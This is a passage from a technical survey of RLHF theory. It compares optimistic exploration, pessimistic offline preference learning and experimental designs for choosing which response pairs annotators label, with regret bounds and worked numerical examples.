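Suppose a few unlucky labels give A, the best of the four responses, a learned reward of −2 instead of 2, while the other three rewards are correct. Training with β = 0.5 then cuts A's probability from 10% to about 0.016%. Only about one in seven batches of 500 pairs will contain A, so the loop is likely to converge to B. The regret is only 0.2 because B is nearly as good as A, but it could be arbitrarily large if B were worse.

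Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can last a very long time. They consider a single prompt with two responses and a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. In each round, one pair sampled from the current policy is labelled. For β below about 0.087, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum in the penalised objective. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. These values of β are realistic. Li and Yan (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was around 0.01 to 0.02, although the comparison is rough because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

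I think this is the decisive objection to relying on the policy's own samples alone.

 The usual reply is to make the policy look for what it has missed.

### Optimistic exploration

Optimism means acting on the most favourable reward function that the data still allow. If a response is as good as that function predicts, the policy has found something better. If it isn't, the labels correct its score, as they did for D. Responses that would have been underrated are therefore overrated instead, and the loop can fix that error.

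Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), build this into the reward model. They choose the r that maximises

Σᵢ log σ(r(y⁺ᵢ) − r(y⁻ᵢ)) + α·max_π J_r(π),

where J_r is the penalised objective with r as the reward. The second term is the bonus. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, it favours those under which some policy could do very well. Adding a constant to every score would raise the bonus without changing any comparison, so the average reward under a fixed calibration policy must be zero.

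Under a KL penalty, such a bonus changes the trained policy if the zero-average condition holds, by making the calibration policy's responses less likely. Li and colleagues criticise the bonus because they prove that it leaves the policy unchanged in their set-up. That set-up omits the zero-average condition, so adding a constant to every reward is enough to earn the whole bonus.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds a similar bonus to DPO with a one-line change. In each round i, XPO compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹᵢ from π_ref. It adds the term α·Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ) to the loss, so minimising the loss pushes probability away from π_ref's responses, except where the labels show that they are good.

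XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of coverage by π_ref. Coverability is the smallest number C_cov for which some distribution μ satisfies π(y) ≤ C_cov·μ(y) for every candidate policy π and every response y. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, even if π_ref almost never gives one of them. If the candidate policies include π* and their density ratios to π_ref are bounded, XPO comes within ε of the best value of the penalised objective after about C_cov·log|Π|/ε² rounds, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The full bound also has a factor exponential in the range of rewards, but none exponential in 1/β.

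VPO's guarantee is weaker. For linear rewards with weights of length at most C, its total loss over T rounds is of order exp(2C + C/β)·√(κdT), where κ is the largest density ratio between the calibration policy and π_ref. The average loss per round therefore falls towards zero, but with C = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 160,000.

Both guarantees assume that training finds the exact optimum of the objective with its bonus. Xie and colleagues note that their objective is non-convex and expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. Coverability may also be very large for language models if the candidate policies can each concentrate on a different response.

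A bonus may be unnecessary when β is large. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under KL regularisation, sampling from the policy that looks best on current estimates gives a total loss of order log T without a bonus. The KL penalty maintains some exploration because, if learned rewards span at most R, no response's probability falls below exp(−R/β) times its probability under π_ref. With R = 1, that factor is 0.37 at β = 1 but about 10⁻⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. The log T result is compatible with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues if the constant multiplying log T becomes huge for small β.

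Even an optimistic policy can collect labels on pairs that don't help identify the best response. Li and Yan give an example with three responses, a₀, a₁ and a₂, where a₀ is the best and π_ref gives all three equally often. VPO's bonus can favour a₁ and a₂ because their rewards relative to a₀ are uncertain. But VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it keeps comparing a₁ with a₂, which gives no information about a₀. However strong the bonus, there is at least a 16% chance that every policy after the first loses at least 0.5 for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

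XPO avoids this problem by comparing the current policy's response with one from π_ref. But if π_ref nearly always gives a bad response, the current policy's response wins almost every time, and the labels hardly distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which also improves during training. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing with an explicit uncertainty bonus. For a single prompt, Li and Yan prove that the total loss grows at most as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. However, their bound also grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for full-length text unless responses share features.

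## The case for the best policy's responses against a reference, with pessimism

Keeping a reward model accurate on the policy's own responses takes new labels each time the policy changes. Developers with only one fixed set of labels can instead use pessimism, which means training the policy to avoid responses whose reward is uncertain given those labels. The reward model then only needs to be accurate on pairs that compare a response from the best policy with one from a known reference, usually π_ref.

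### Removing the final policy from the bound

Pessimistic training uses a confidence set of reward functions instead of a single r̂. The set contains every candidate reward function whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a margin ζ of the highest. Suppose annotators labelled 500 pairs from π_ref, in which D appeared once and beat C. Lowering D's learned reward from 4, as in model 3, to −2 reduces the log-likelihood by only about 2, because it makes only that one label less likely. Lowering A's from 2 to −2 reduces it by about 130, because A appears in about 90 comparisons with B and C. With a margin of 5, the set includes the reward function with D's reward lowered but not the one with A's lowered.

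Write V_r(π) for the average of r over π's responses. Training chooses the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over π_ref:

π̂ = the π that maximises L(π), where L(π) = min over r in the set of [V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref)].

Without the subtraction, the minimum could fall just because some reward function in the set scores every response lower by a constant.

Suppose the set contains the true reward r*, and let r̃ be the reward function in the set that gives the minimum for π*. Then:

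1. V*(π̂) − V*(π_ref) ≥ L(π̂), because r* is in the set and the minimum can't exceed its value.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), because π̂ maximises L.
3. L(π*) = V_r̃(π*) − V_r̃(π_ref), by the choice of r̃.

So π̂'s true advantage over π_ref is at least the advantage that r̃ gives π*. Subtracting both from π*'s true advantage gives

**regret ≤ E[δ(y, y′)], where y comes from π*, y′ comes from π_ref, and δ is the pair error of r̃.**

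Here y′ comes from π_ref, which developers can sample before training, rather than from π̂ as in the original regret inequality. The drawback is that the bound now depends on the error of r̃ rather than r̂, so the labels must be informative enough that no reward function in the set badly underrates π* relative to π_ref. The same steps work for any comparator policy and any known reference distribution. If training includes a KL penalty, they bound the loss in the penalised objective.

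For model 3, suppose the labels determine the rewards of A, B and C to within 0.1 but D's only to within 6:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 4 |
| Width | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.1 | −2 |
| True reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | −1 |

π_ref's average reward shifts all four lower bounds equally, so the table leaves it out. A has the highest lower bound, so training chooses A and the regret is zero. The reward model still overrates D by 5, but that no longer matters. An optimistic method would choose D, whose upper bound is 10, but with fixed labels annotators can't correct that choice.

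Pessimism does need good labels on the best response. If A were the response with a width of 6, its lower bound would be −4, and training would choose B.

### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues worked this out for linear rewards, where the worst case has a formula. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂, and the lower bound on a policy's value is

L(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − b·‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

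Here φ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a fixed reference vector, and Σ is the design matrix divided by the number of labels, n. The radius b is of order √(d/n), times a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The first term is the learned reward, and the second penalizes policies whose average features differ from v in directions where the labelled pairs rarely vary.

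The regret is then at most of order b·‖φ(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The norm is the same kind of standard error that the design matrix gives for a pair of responses. With pessimism, this error has to be small only for one vector, the best policy's average features minus v, whereas accuracy on all pairs requires it to be small for every pair. Because this vector averages over prompts, the bound limits average regret, not regret on the worst prompt.

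An example from Zhu and colleagues shows why v is necessary. Take one prompt with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has a feature difference of (0, 1) or (0, −1), so the labels give no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the standard error for the response (1, 1) grows without limit as the λ in the design matrix shrinks. Subtracting v = (1, 0) instead leaves (0, 1), whose standard error is at most 1. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so uncertainty about it is irrelevant to the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

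They also prove that plain maximum likelihood can fail however much data it gets. In one problem with four actions, a policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls as 1/√n with high probability.

The responses A to D show how such a failure arises. Suppose the dataset, however large, contains exactly one comparison with D, against C. As before, D wins it 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood ranks D first and the resulting policy has a regret of 3, so the expected regret is at least 0.8. More labels on A, B and C don't help a policy that maximises r̂, but they do help a pessimistic policy, because they narrow the intervals for A and B while D's stays wide.

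Pessimism also has the best possible rate for its setting. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², every method has regret of at least order Λ·√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term ‖φ(π*)‖_{Σ⁻¹} is at most Λ. This matches the upper bound up to constants.

Under a G-optimal design, the coverage term Λ is at most √d for every policy, which gives a regret of order d/√n, the rate that Scheid and colleagues found for accuracy on all pairs. If a dataset covers the best policy so well that Λ is a small constant, the rate improves to √(d/n), which is about 28 times smaller with 768 features. But developers can't directly design a dataset with this coverage, because they don't know the best policy's features.

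### General reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, uses the likelihood-based confidence set and the max–min choice of policy described above. Its guarantee depends on a concentrability coefficient for preferences:

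C = max over r in the class of E[δ(y, y′)] / √(E[δ(y₀, y₁)²]),

where δ is the pair error of r, y comes from π*, y′ from the reference, and y₀ and y₁ are the two responses in a labelled pair. If the maximum is negative, C is zero. C is the largest factor by which a reward function's error on the pairs that matter can exceed its root mean squared error on the labelled pairs.

The labels keep the root mean squared error small for every reward function in the confidence set. Multiplying it by C gives the guarantee. For a class R that contains the true reward, with probability at least 1 − α,

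regret ≤ constant · C · κ · √(log(|R|/α)/n).

For infinite classes, a measure of the class's complexity replaces |R|. The logarithm of this measure is about d for linear rewards. The bound is proportional to κ, the same sigmoid constant as before, so the guarantee is weak unless rewards have a small range.

If the class allows any reward function and the labelled pairs come from π_ref, C is about 2.1 for the policy that always gives A and about 22 for the one that always gives D. Since the number of labels needed is proportional to C², a guarantee that had to cover D would take about 111 times as many labels as one that only had to cover A. Theorists call the weaker requirement, that the data cover one comparator policy, single-policy coverage. The stronger requirement, all-policy coverage, is that the data cover every policy in the class. It applies when training maximises a single learned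 reward, because training may then arrive at any of those policies, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

Suppose the first response in each labelled pair comes from a distribution μ₀ and the second from the reference. Then C is at most the square root of the largest value of π*(y)/μ₀(y), so only the first response's distribution has to cover the best policy. If a tenth of the first responses came from π* itself, the ratio would be at most 10 and C at most about 3.2.

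C is zero when the comparator policy is the reference itself, so the final policy is at least as good as the reference as long as the confidence set contains r*. Maximising r̂ does not guarantee this. The policy trained on model 3 earns −1, while π_ref earns 0.74 on average.

### Whole responses or single steps

A response is a sequence of steps, such as tokens or an agent's actions. In reinforcement learning theory, each step consists of a state, which summarises the situation, and the action taken in it. Per-step coverage is the largest ratio of how often a state and action occur together under the best policy to how often they do in the data. Whole-response coverage is the ratio of the probabilities of entire responses, and it can be far larger. If the best policy is twice as likely as π_ref to take each of 100 actions, and the actions don't affect the state, the per-step ratio is 2 and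 the whole-response ratio is about 10³⁰.

Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage can be useless when annotators compare whole responses. In a two-step version of their example, there is one state at each step and two possible actions, a and b. Half of the responses in the data are (a, b) and the other half are (b, a). Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is 2. Now consider two possible true rewards:

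- Action a earns 1 at each step and b earns 0, so the best response is (a, a).
- Action b earns 1 at each step and a earns 0, so the best response is (b, b).

Under either reward, both responses in the data earn a total of 1. Each is equally likely to be preferred in every comparison, so no number of labels can distinguish the two rewards. Any policy's regrets under the two rewards add up to 2, so its regret is at least 1 under one of them. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, regret must grow with whole-response coverage at the rate FREEHAND achieves.

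*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) seems to prove the opposite. Its pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, learns a reward for each step from comparisons of whole responses. With H steps and a per-step ratio of C_step for the best policy, OPAC's regret is of order H²·√(C_step/n), up to logarithmic factors and constants from the preference model. The bound doesn't include whole-response coverage.

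The theorem's four main assumptions are that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, the reward class contains the true step rewards, the algorithm's value functions are rich enough for its calculations, and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one Markov policy. A Markov policy's choice at each step depends only on the current state.

The example from Zhan and colleagues has additive step rewards and can satisfy the two conditions on the function classes. But its data don't come from a Markov policy, because the second action is always the opposite of the first even though the state is the same. A Markov policy with the same frequencies would choose a or b with equal probability at each step. A quarter of its responses would be (a, a) and a quarter (b, b), so one pair in eight would compare the two. The better one would win 88% of the time, so these comparisons would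 quickly reveal the true reward.

Jia and colleagues explain why this works in general. A reward model's errors early in a response could cancel its later errors, leaving the total correct on every labelled response. With Markov data, any beginning that leads to a state can combine with any ending that follows it, so the errors can't cancel in every combination. A small error on whole responses therefore implies that the errors on their parts are nearly constant, and per-step coverage is then enough for the small error to carry over to another policy.

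For text, however, the disagreement mostly disappears. In the usual token-level setup, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that per-step coverage then essentially reduces to whole-response coverage, since the last state contains almost the entire response. In the example, the data never contain *a* followed by *a*, so the per-step ratio would be infinite. Ren and Xie's theorem is more useful for robots, which can reach the same position by different routes.

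It also matters that the reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof in which one mistake ruins the result. They show that any method may then need on the order of 2^H labelled responses, even when the per-step ratio is at most 2 and the labels report success directly. Learning a 30-digit binary code from random guesses is hard for the same reason, since each guess has a one-in-two chance of getting any given digit right but only about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting them all right.

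Annotators could also compare single steps. Zhan and colleagues analyse choices between two next actions, where the annotator judges which leads to the better outcome if the best policy then takes over. If the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, the number of labels needed to reach a regret of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The data must still cover the states that the best policy visits, which for text are long prefixes of its responses. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible actions.

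### Computing the worst case

The max–min problem is hard to solve exactly. Every candidate policy has its own worst reward function, and Zhan and colleagues say that this step of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general. They propose replacing the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty of weight ω:

max over π, min over r of: V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) − ω·Σᵢ log σ(r(y⁺ᵢ) − r(y⁻ᵢ)).

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise its advantage under the current reward function. The second changes the reward function to lower that advantage, while keeping it close to the labels. When the policy moves towards D, the second update can lower D's score and still fit the labels almost as well, because only one label conflicts with the lower score. Zhan and colleagues describe how to estimate both gradients from samples, but they report no experiments with this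 version.

VPO, the optimistic method of Cen and colleagues, also has an offline version that subtracts the bonus. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, it favors those under which no policy can do very well. With linear rewards and a KL penalty, this is the problem above with the maximum and minimum swapped, which doesn't change the solution. Developers can therefore fit one pessimistic reward model and train the policy on it, rather than search for the worst reward function for each policy.

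A cruder approximation is to train several reward models on resampled labels and give each response the lowest of their scores. About 37% of the resampled datasets would omit D's only comparison, so nothing in them would push D's score up. But reward models that start from the same language model may extrapolate in the same way, so the lowest score can still be too high. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest a penalty that keeps the policy close to π_ref.

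### When the confidence set misses the true reward

The first step of the derivation fails if the set doesn't contain r*. If developers gave D a width of 1 instead of 6 in model 3, D's lower bound would be 3. Training would then choose D and lose 3, just as it would without pessimism.

Widths that are too large can prevent the policy from improving. If D kept its width of 6 but A, B and C each had a width of 1.3, no response would have a guaranteed advantage over π_ref, so training would leave the policy unchanged and miss an available gain of 1.26. The theory is little help in choosing the width for a neural network, because ζ depends on the complexity of the reward class and on a constant that Zhan and colleagues don't specify.

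More labels don't correct the error from a reward class that lacks the true reward, or from annotators whose choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. They shrink the confidence set around the best-fitting reward function in the class, even if that function is wrong, so the policy is chosen with less caution while the error remains.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, do not assume that a reward exists. They estimate the probability that one response beats another, which allows circular preferences, and apply pessimism to that estimate. Without a reward, the best policy is the one that does best against its strongest opponent, so their guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy's responses paired with those of any other policy, rather than with those of one fixed reference.

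### Whether fixed data can cover the best policy

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have the coverage their theorem needs. They use a figure that Bai and colleagues published in 2022 to estimate that the average density ratio between the trained policy and the initial one exceeds exp(25), or about 70 billion, during RLHF. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's small open models, using Gemma-7B to write responses for training Gemma-2B. They conclude that developers are unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a fixed dataset.

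With a density ratio of exp(25), the limit on C is about 270,000, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of that limit, so a guarantee based on density ratios isn't useful here. The Gemma result suggests that taking responses from a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. However, neither measurement involves the best policy. The trained policy in the first measurement may have moved far from π_ref partly because it was exploiting errors in r̂.

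Ye and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question either. Their online method, which collected labels over three rounds, won 78% of comparisons with a policy trained on fixed data. But they trained their fixed-data policies with DPO and a related method called IPO, not with their pessimistic algorithm, and the online method also used more comparisons per prompt.

A large density ratio need not mean poor coverage. Ratios multiply over tokens, so if each token in a 250-token response is about 10% more likely under the new policy, the ratio for the whole response is about exp(25). The two policies may still write responses with similar features. C depends only on errors that some reward function in the class could make, so it can be small even when the density ratio is very large.

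Suppose the reward is linear in one feature, such as the amount of detail, and the best policy's average is three standard deviations above π_ref's. If the labelled pairs come from π_ref, C is 3/√2, or about 2.1, even if π_ref never produces the best policy's responses. If the best policy is three standard deviations away on each of 768 uncorrelated features, C is about 59. With 100,000 comparisons, C·√(d/n) is then about 5 units of reward, before multiplying by the constants. A bound based on the density ratio would be far larger, but this one is still too large to be useful for most reward scales.

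The improvement depends on the reward staying linear beyond the labelled responses. Annotators may prefer more detail throughout the range that π_ref produces, but three standard deviations further out, the extra detail may be padding. If the class contains only linear functions, every reward function that fits the labels well will keep rising with detail, so the confidence set will be narrow and a pessimistic method will still favor the padded responses. A more flexible class would protect against this mistake by including reward functions that level off or fall, but it would also make C larger.

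## The case for pairs among the candidates for best

Pessimism helps developers make good use of a fixed set of labels. Developers who can buy more can use the labels they have to choose which responses to compare next. Once the labels show that a response is clearly worse than another, it can't be the best, and developers don't need to know how bad it is. They can use the remaining labels on the candidates, the responses that might still be the best.

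The regret inequality supports focusing on pairs of candidates. Suppose the best response is a candidate and the final policy gives only candidates. If the reward model's error is at most ε on every pair of candidates, the regret is at most ε, however large the errors on discarded responses are.

In the earlier example of responses A to D, each with its own score, about ten comparisons of A with C and ten of A with D put A ahead of both by two standard errors. Developers can then discard C and D and use about 400 comparisons to separate A from B. Spreading comparisons evenly over the six pairs, the G-optimal design here, would take about 1,800 to separate A from B equally well.

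Discarding responses saves labels when most responses are plainly bad, but not on every problem. The lower bound that Scheid and colleagues proved applies to every way of choosing pairs, and in the hard problems used to prove it, a huge number of responses remain candidates for best until the labels run out.

### The pairs to label and the pairs to get right

As with ODPO, the most useful pairs to label may include bad responses. A small example shows how much this can matter.

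Suppose A has features (1, 0), B has (0.9, 0.1) and C has (0, 1), and the true weights are (2, 0). The rewards are then 2, 1.8 and 0, as before. The feature difference between A and B is (0.1, −0.1), and the difference between A and C is (1, −1), which points in the same direction but is ten times as long. Whatever annotators reveal by comparing A with C therefore also applies to the comparison of A with B.

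The variance of an estimate is roughly one divided by the total Fisher information in the labels. One comparison's Fisher information about the reward difference between A and B is k²·p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) makes lopsided comparisons uninformative, and k is the length of the compared pair's feature difference divided by the length of the feature difference between A and B.

| True weights | Pair compared | Better response wins | k² | Information about A and B |
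|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | A and B | 55% | 1 | 0.248 |
| (2, 0) | A and C | 88% | 100 | 10.5 |
| (8, 0) | A and B | 69% | 1 | 0.214 |
| (8, 0) | A and C | 99.97% | 100 | 0.034 |

With the original weights, comparing A with C is about 42 times as informative as comparing A with B, so about ten comparisons of A with C provide as much information as 400 of A with B. If all rewards are four times larger, C almost never wins, and comparing A with B becomes about 6 times as informative as comparing A with C. Along a given direction, the most informative comparison has a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

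The best pairs to label depend on the rewards that the labels are meant to reveal, so developers have to choose pairs using their current estimate of those rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that methods that do this often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

### Transductive design

A transductive design keeps the two sets of pairs separate. Let Z contain the feature differences of the pairs that annotators may compare, and let Y contain those that the reward model must get right. The design divides the labels among the pairs in Z so as to minimise

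**max over y in Y of yᵀV(w)⁻¹y.**

The shares w and the matrix V(w) are the same as in G-optimal design, which is the special case where Y and Z are the same set. For comparisons, developers can also weight each term of V by the estimated p(1 − p).

In *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) used such a design to find the best of several options when each query returns one option's reward plus noise. In their test problem, each of d options has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and only the first feature earns any reward. One extra option is the first option rotated by 0.01 radians towards the second. The first and extra options are the top two, and their rewards differ by only 0.0001. The best way to tell them apart is to query the second option, which earns nothing, because the top two differ almost entirely in the second feature.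 Querying the top two instead would take about 40,000 times as many queries for the same precision.

A design fixed in advance doesn't take account of which options are leading, so it has to measure all d features precisely enough to detect a gap of 0.0001. Soare and colleagues therefore repeat three steps:

1. Query options according to the transductive design for differences among the current candidates.
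2. Estimate the weights from the new answers.
3. Discard every option that another one beats by more than the margin of error, and compute a new design for the rest.

The new design can still query discarded options. In simulations, the number of queries this method needed changed little as the number of features, d, rose from 2 to 10, while the fixed designs needed more and more. Soare and colleagues keep the design fixed within each phase because the confidence bound they use for fully adaptive queries is wider by a factor of about √d. In their simulations, the wider bound cancelled the benefit of full adaptivity.

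Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, allow the options that can be queried to differ from the options to choose between. A laboratory might test a drug at doses too dangerous for patients, for example, because the results help to predict which safe dose works best. The paper proves that, with Gaussian noise of variance one, any method that finds the best option x* with probability at least 1 − α needs on average at least

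log(1/(2.4α)) · min over w, max over x ≠ x* of ‖φ(x*) − φ(x)‖²_{V(w)⁻¹} / gap(x)²

queries, where gap(x) is how far x's reward falls below the best. An option twice as far behind tolerates four times the variance. The number of features alone therefore doesn't determine the cost. It also matters how close the competitors are and in which features they differ.

Their algorithm, RAGE, halves the gap it can detect in each round and matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. They also show how much adapting can reduce the number of queries. For any γ > 0, there are problems on which every fixed design needs about d/γ queries, while the lower bound is only about d + 1/γ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In its summary of the field, the 2026 paper *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* still recommends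 a design based on differences between candidates over G-optimal design.

Developers who want accuracy on all pairs can also get part of this saving. Zhao and Jun give an example with d pairs that share no features, where one pair has a small reward gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Always querying the most uncertain pair takes about d/ε² labels, but their method takes about d + 1/ε². A method that only looks for the best response can save more, because it can ignore near ties between bad responses.

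### Candidate policies

An agent that acts over many steps has too many possible behaviours to list, so some methods use candidate policies instead. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person with unknown tastes. The robot can make only four moves, and only two routes could be optimal. Both routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn.

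Their method, IDRL, maintains a probability distribution over reward functions. It works as follows:

1. Sample several reward functions and train a policy on each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Choose the query that should reduce this uncertainty most.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and repeat, refreshing the candidates from time to time.

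The query doesn't have to compare the two candidates. When beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, IDRL picks the pair of policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then picks the query that leaves the smallest variance in that difference. This is a transductive design with one target at a time.

The evidence that IDRL needs fewer labels comes from experiments with simulated feedback. In one test, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, IDRL's policies had regrets of 2.4 and 2.2, while the best of three other query methods had regrets of 11.8 and 15. Lindner and colleagues also found that IDRL could produce much better policies without learning a more accurate reward overall, as one would expect if only the differences between candidates matter.

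Results from comparisons were less consistent. With 1,400 comparisons of clips on each of eight standard control tasks, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random queries on a few tasks.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can't experiment, as in intensive care. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns from past records how the environment responds to actions. A policy is a candidate if it is optimal under some reward function in the confidence set. Sim-OPRL selects the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, simulates a trajectory from each and asks an expert which trajectory is better. After the last query, it chooses a policy pessimistically.

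Their theorem bounds the regret by the error from the environment model plus

2κ·√(c·log(N/α)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant and N measures the complexity of the reward class. If experts instead compare trajectories from the records, a concentrability coefficient multiplies this term. Pace and colleagues say it disappears because Sim-OPRL's queries cover the policy that matters.

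This guarantee seems to contradict a known lower bound. For linear rewards, log N is about d, so the regret would fall as √(d/n) when rewards have a small range. But the lower bound from Scheid and colleagues is of order d/√n, which is larger. The theorem probably needs another factor of about √d, which would make its rate no better than that of ODPO, their method for accuracy on all pairs.

In the experiments, Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels than choosing the most uncertain pairs from recorded trajectories. To come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, it needed 225 comparisons instead of 642 in a simulation of patients with sepsis, 4 instead of 30 in a small artificial problem, and 41 to 50 instead of 53 to 71 in three other tasks. Some of the gain may come from simulating new trajectories rather than from focusing on candidates, since the other method could only use recorded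 ones. Sim-OPRL also compares candidates only with each other, so it would miss a query like A against C.

Candidates can also come from demonstrations. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) first trains a policy to imitate an expert and then considers only policies close to it. The allowed distance shrinks as 1/√n with n demonstrations, and the regret bound for a fixed number of comparisons approaches zero as n grows. This assumes that the expert follows the best policy, but RLHF usually starts from a model that already imitates people and tries to improve on it, so the best policy may not be among those close to the starting model.

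### Near ties

Searching for the exact best response can also waste labels. The lower bound on the number of labels needed grows as one over the squared gap between two responses, so an exact tie would take infinitely many. Because this gap can be arbitrarily small, Scheid and colleagues reject best-response identification as a goal for RLHF and minimise regret instead.

But developers can stop earlier. Fiez and colleagues note that their algorithm can return an option within ε of the best. If a loss of 0.5 is acceptable, the example with separate scores needs only about 65 comparisons of A with B instead of 400. IDRL also avoids most of this waste because it targets differences in total reward, which are small for policies that nearly tie.

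### Discarding the best response

A more serious risk is that the algorithm discards the best response. RAGE avoids this with high probability if the reward is linear in the features. But suppose B's true reward is 0.5 higher than its features imply, which makes B better than A by 0.3. Comparisons of A with C can't reveal this and only make the algorithm more confident that A is better, so it discards B. About 180 direct comparisons of A with B would expose the mistake. Developers should therefore probably compare strong candidates directly before discarding any of them, even if the theory favours other pairs.

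Discarding can also be reversible. The algorithm of Soare and colleagues reconsiders every option in each phase, so an option it wrongly discards can return. RAGE discards options permanently, which Fiez and colleagues credit for its better guarantee.

A KL penalty makes it harder to ignore any response, because the best policy under the penalty is a mixture of responses. With β = 1, that policy gives C 19% of the time, so C's reward still matters. With β = 0.1, it gives C about once in 100 million responses, so developers can safely ignore C.

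### Candidates for a language model

The set of candidate policies is hard to compute for a language model. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, finding the policies whose difference is most uncertain is intractable even in small reinforcement learning problems. They instead sample reward weights at random, train a policy on them and compare its behaviour with the previous policy's. They then use experimental design to select the most informative comparisons from a batch.

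Each candidate policy still needs its own training. On the eight control tasks, IDRL maintained three extra policies and took about 80 hours instead of 20 on one GPU. Training several large language models just to choose pairs would be expensive. A few policies also may not include the best one.

Choosing among a fixed pool of responses to each prompt takes fewer resources. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with responses from 30 open models. For each prompt, their system estimated every response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, then selected one pair for a language model to judge. They used the resulting data to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each model's improvement over the starting model, measured on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward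 model.

| Pair selected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two likely best responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely best response and its strongest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| A likely best and a likely worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that pairing the likely best responses with each other worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The methods that did this identified strong responses, but the two responses in a pair were too similar for the model to learn much from them. The two methods that chose pairs with large gaps between the responses produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000.

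These results are a good reason not to label only pairs of candidates, and the calculation for A, B and C suggests why. But they don't show that accuracy among the candidates is unimportant. RewardBench 2 doesn't specifically test whether a reward model can distinguish the candidates for best. DPO also trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, so a pair can be useful for DPO without making a reward model more accurate on the comparisons that matter. With two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, random pairs and pairs of likely best responses did much better than they had with DPO, though only with large datasets. None of the tested methods used a transductive design, which would have labelled the pairs most informative about the candidates.

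### Reusing the reward model

A reward model trained to distinguish one policy's candidates may fail when developers use it for something else. Model 1 in the original four-response example ranks D above C, so a weaker language model that could give only C or D would learn to give D and lose 1. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises to other environments.

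A reward model that is reliable on every pair requires more labels. Zhao and Jun's algorithm chooses its pairs adaptively, then queries all of them a second time, because its final guarantee doesn't hold for labels that influenced which pairs came next. This doubles the number of queries in the main phase. Developers who plan to reuse the reward model may still need fewer labels this way than if they collected new ones for each set of candidates.

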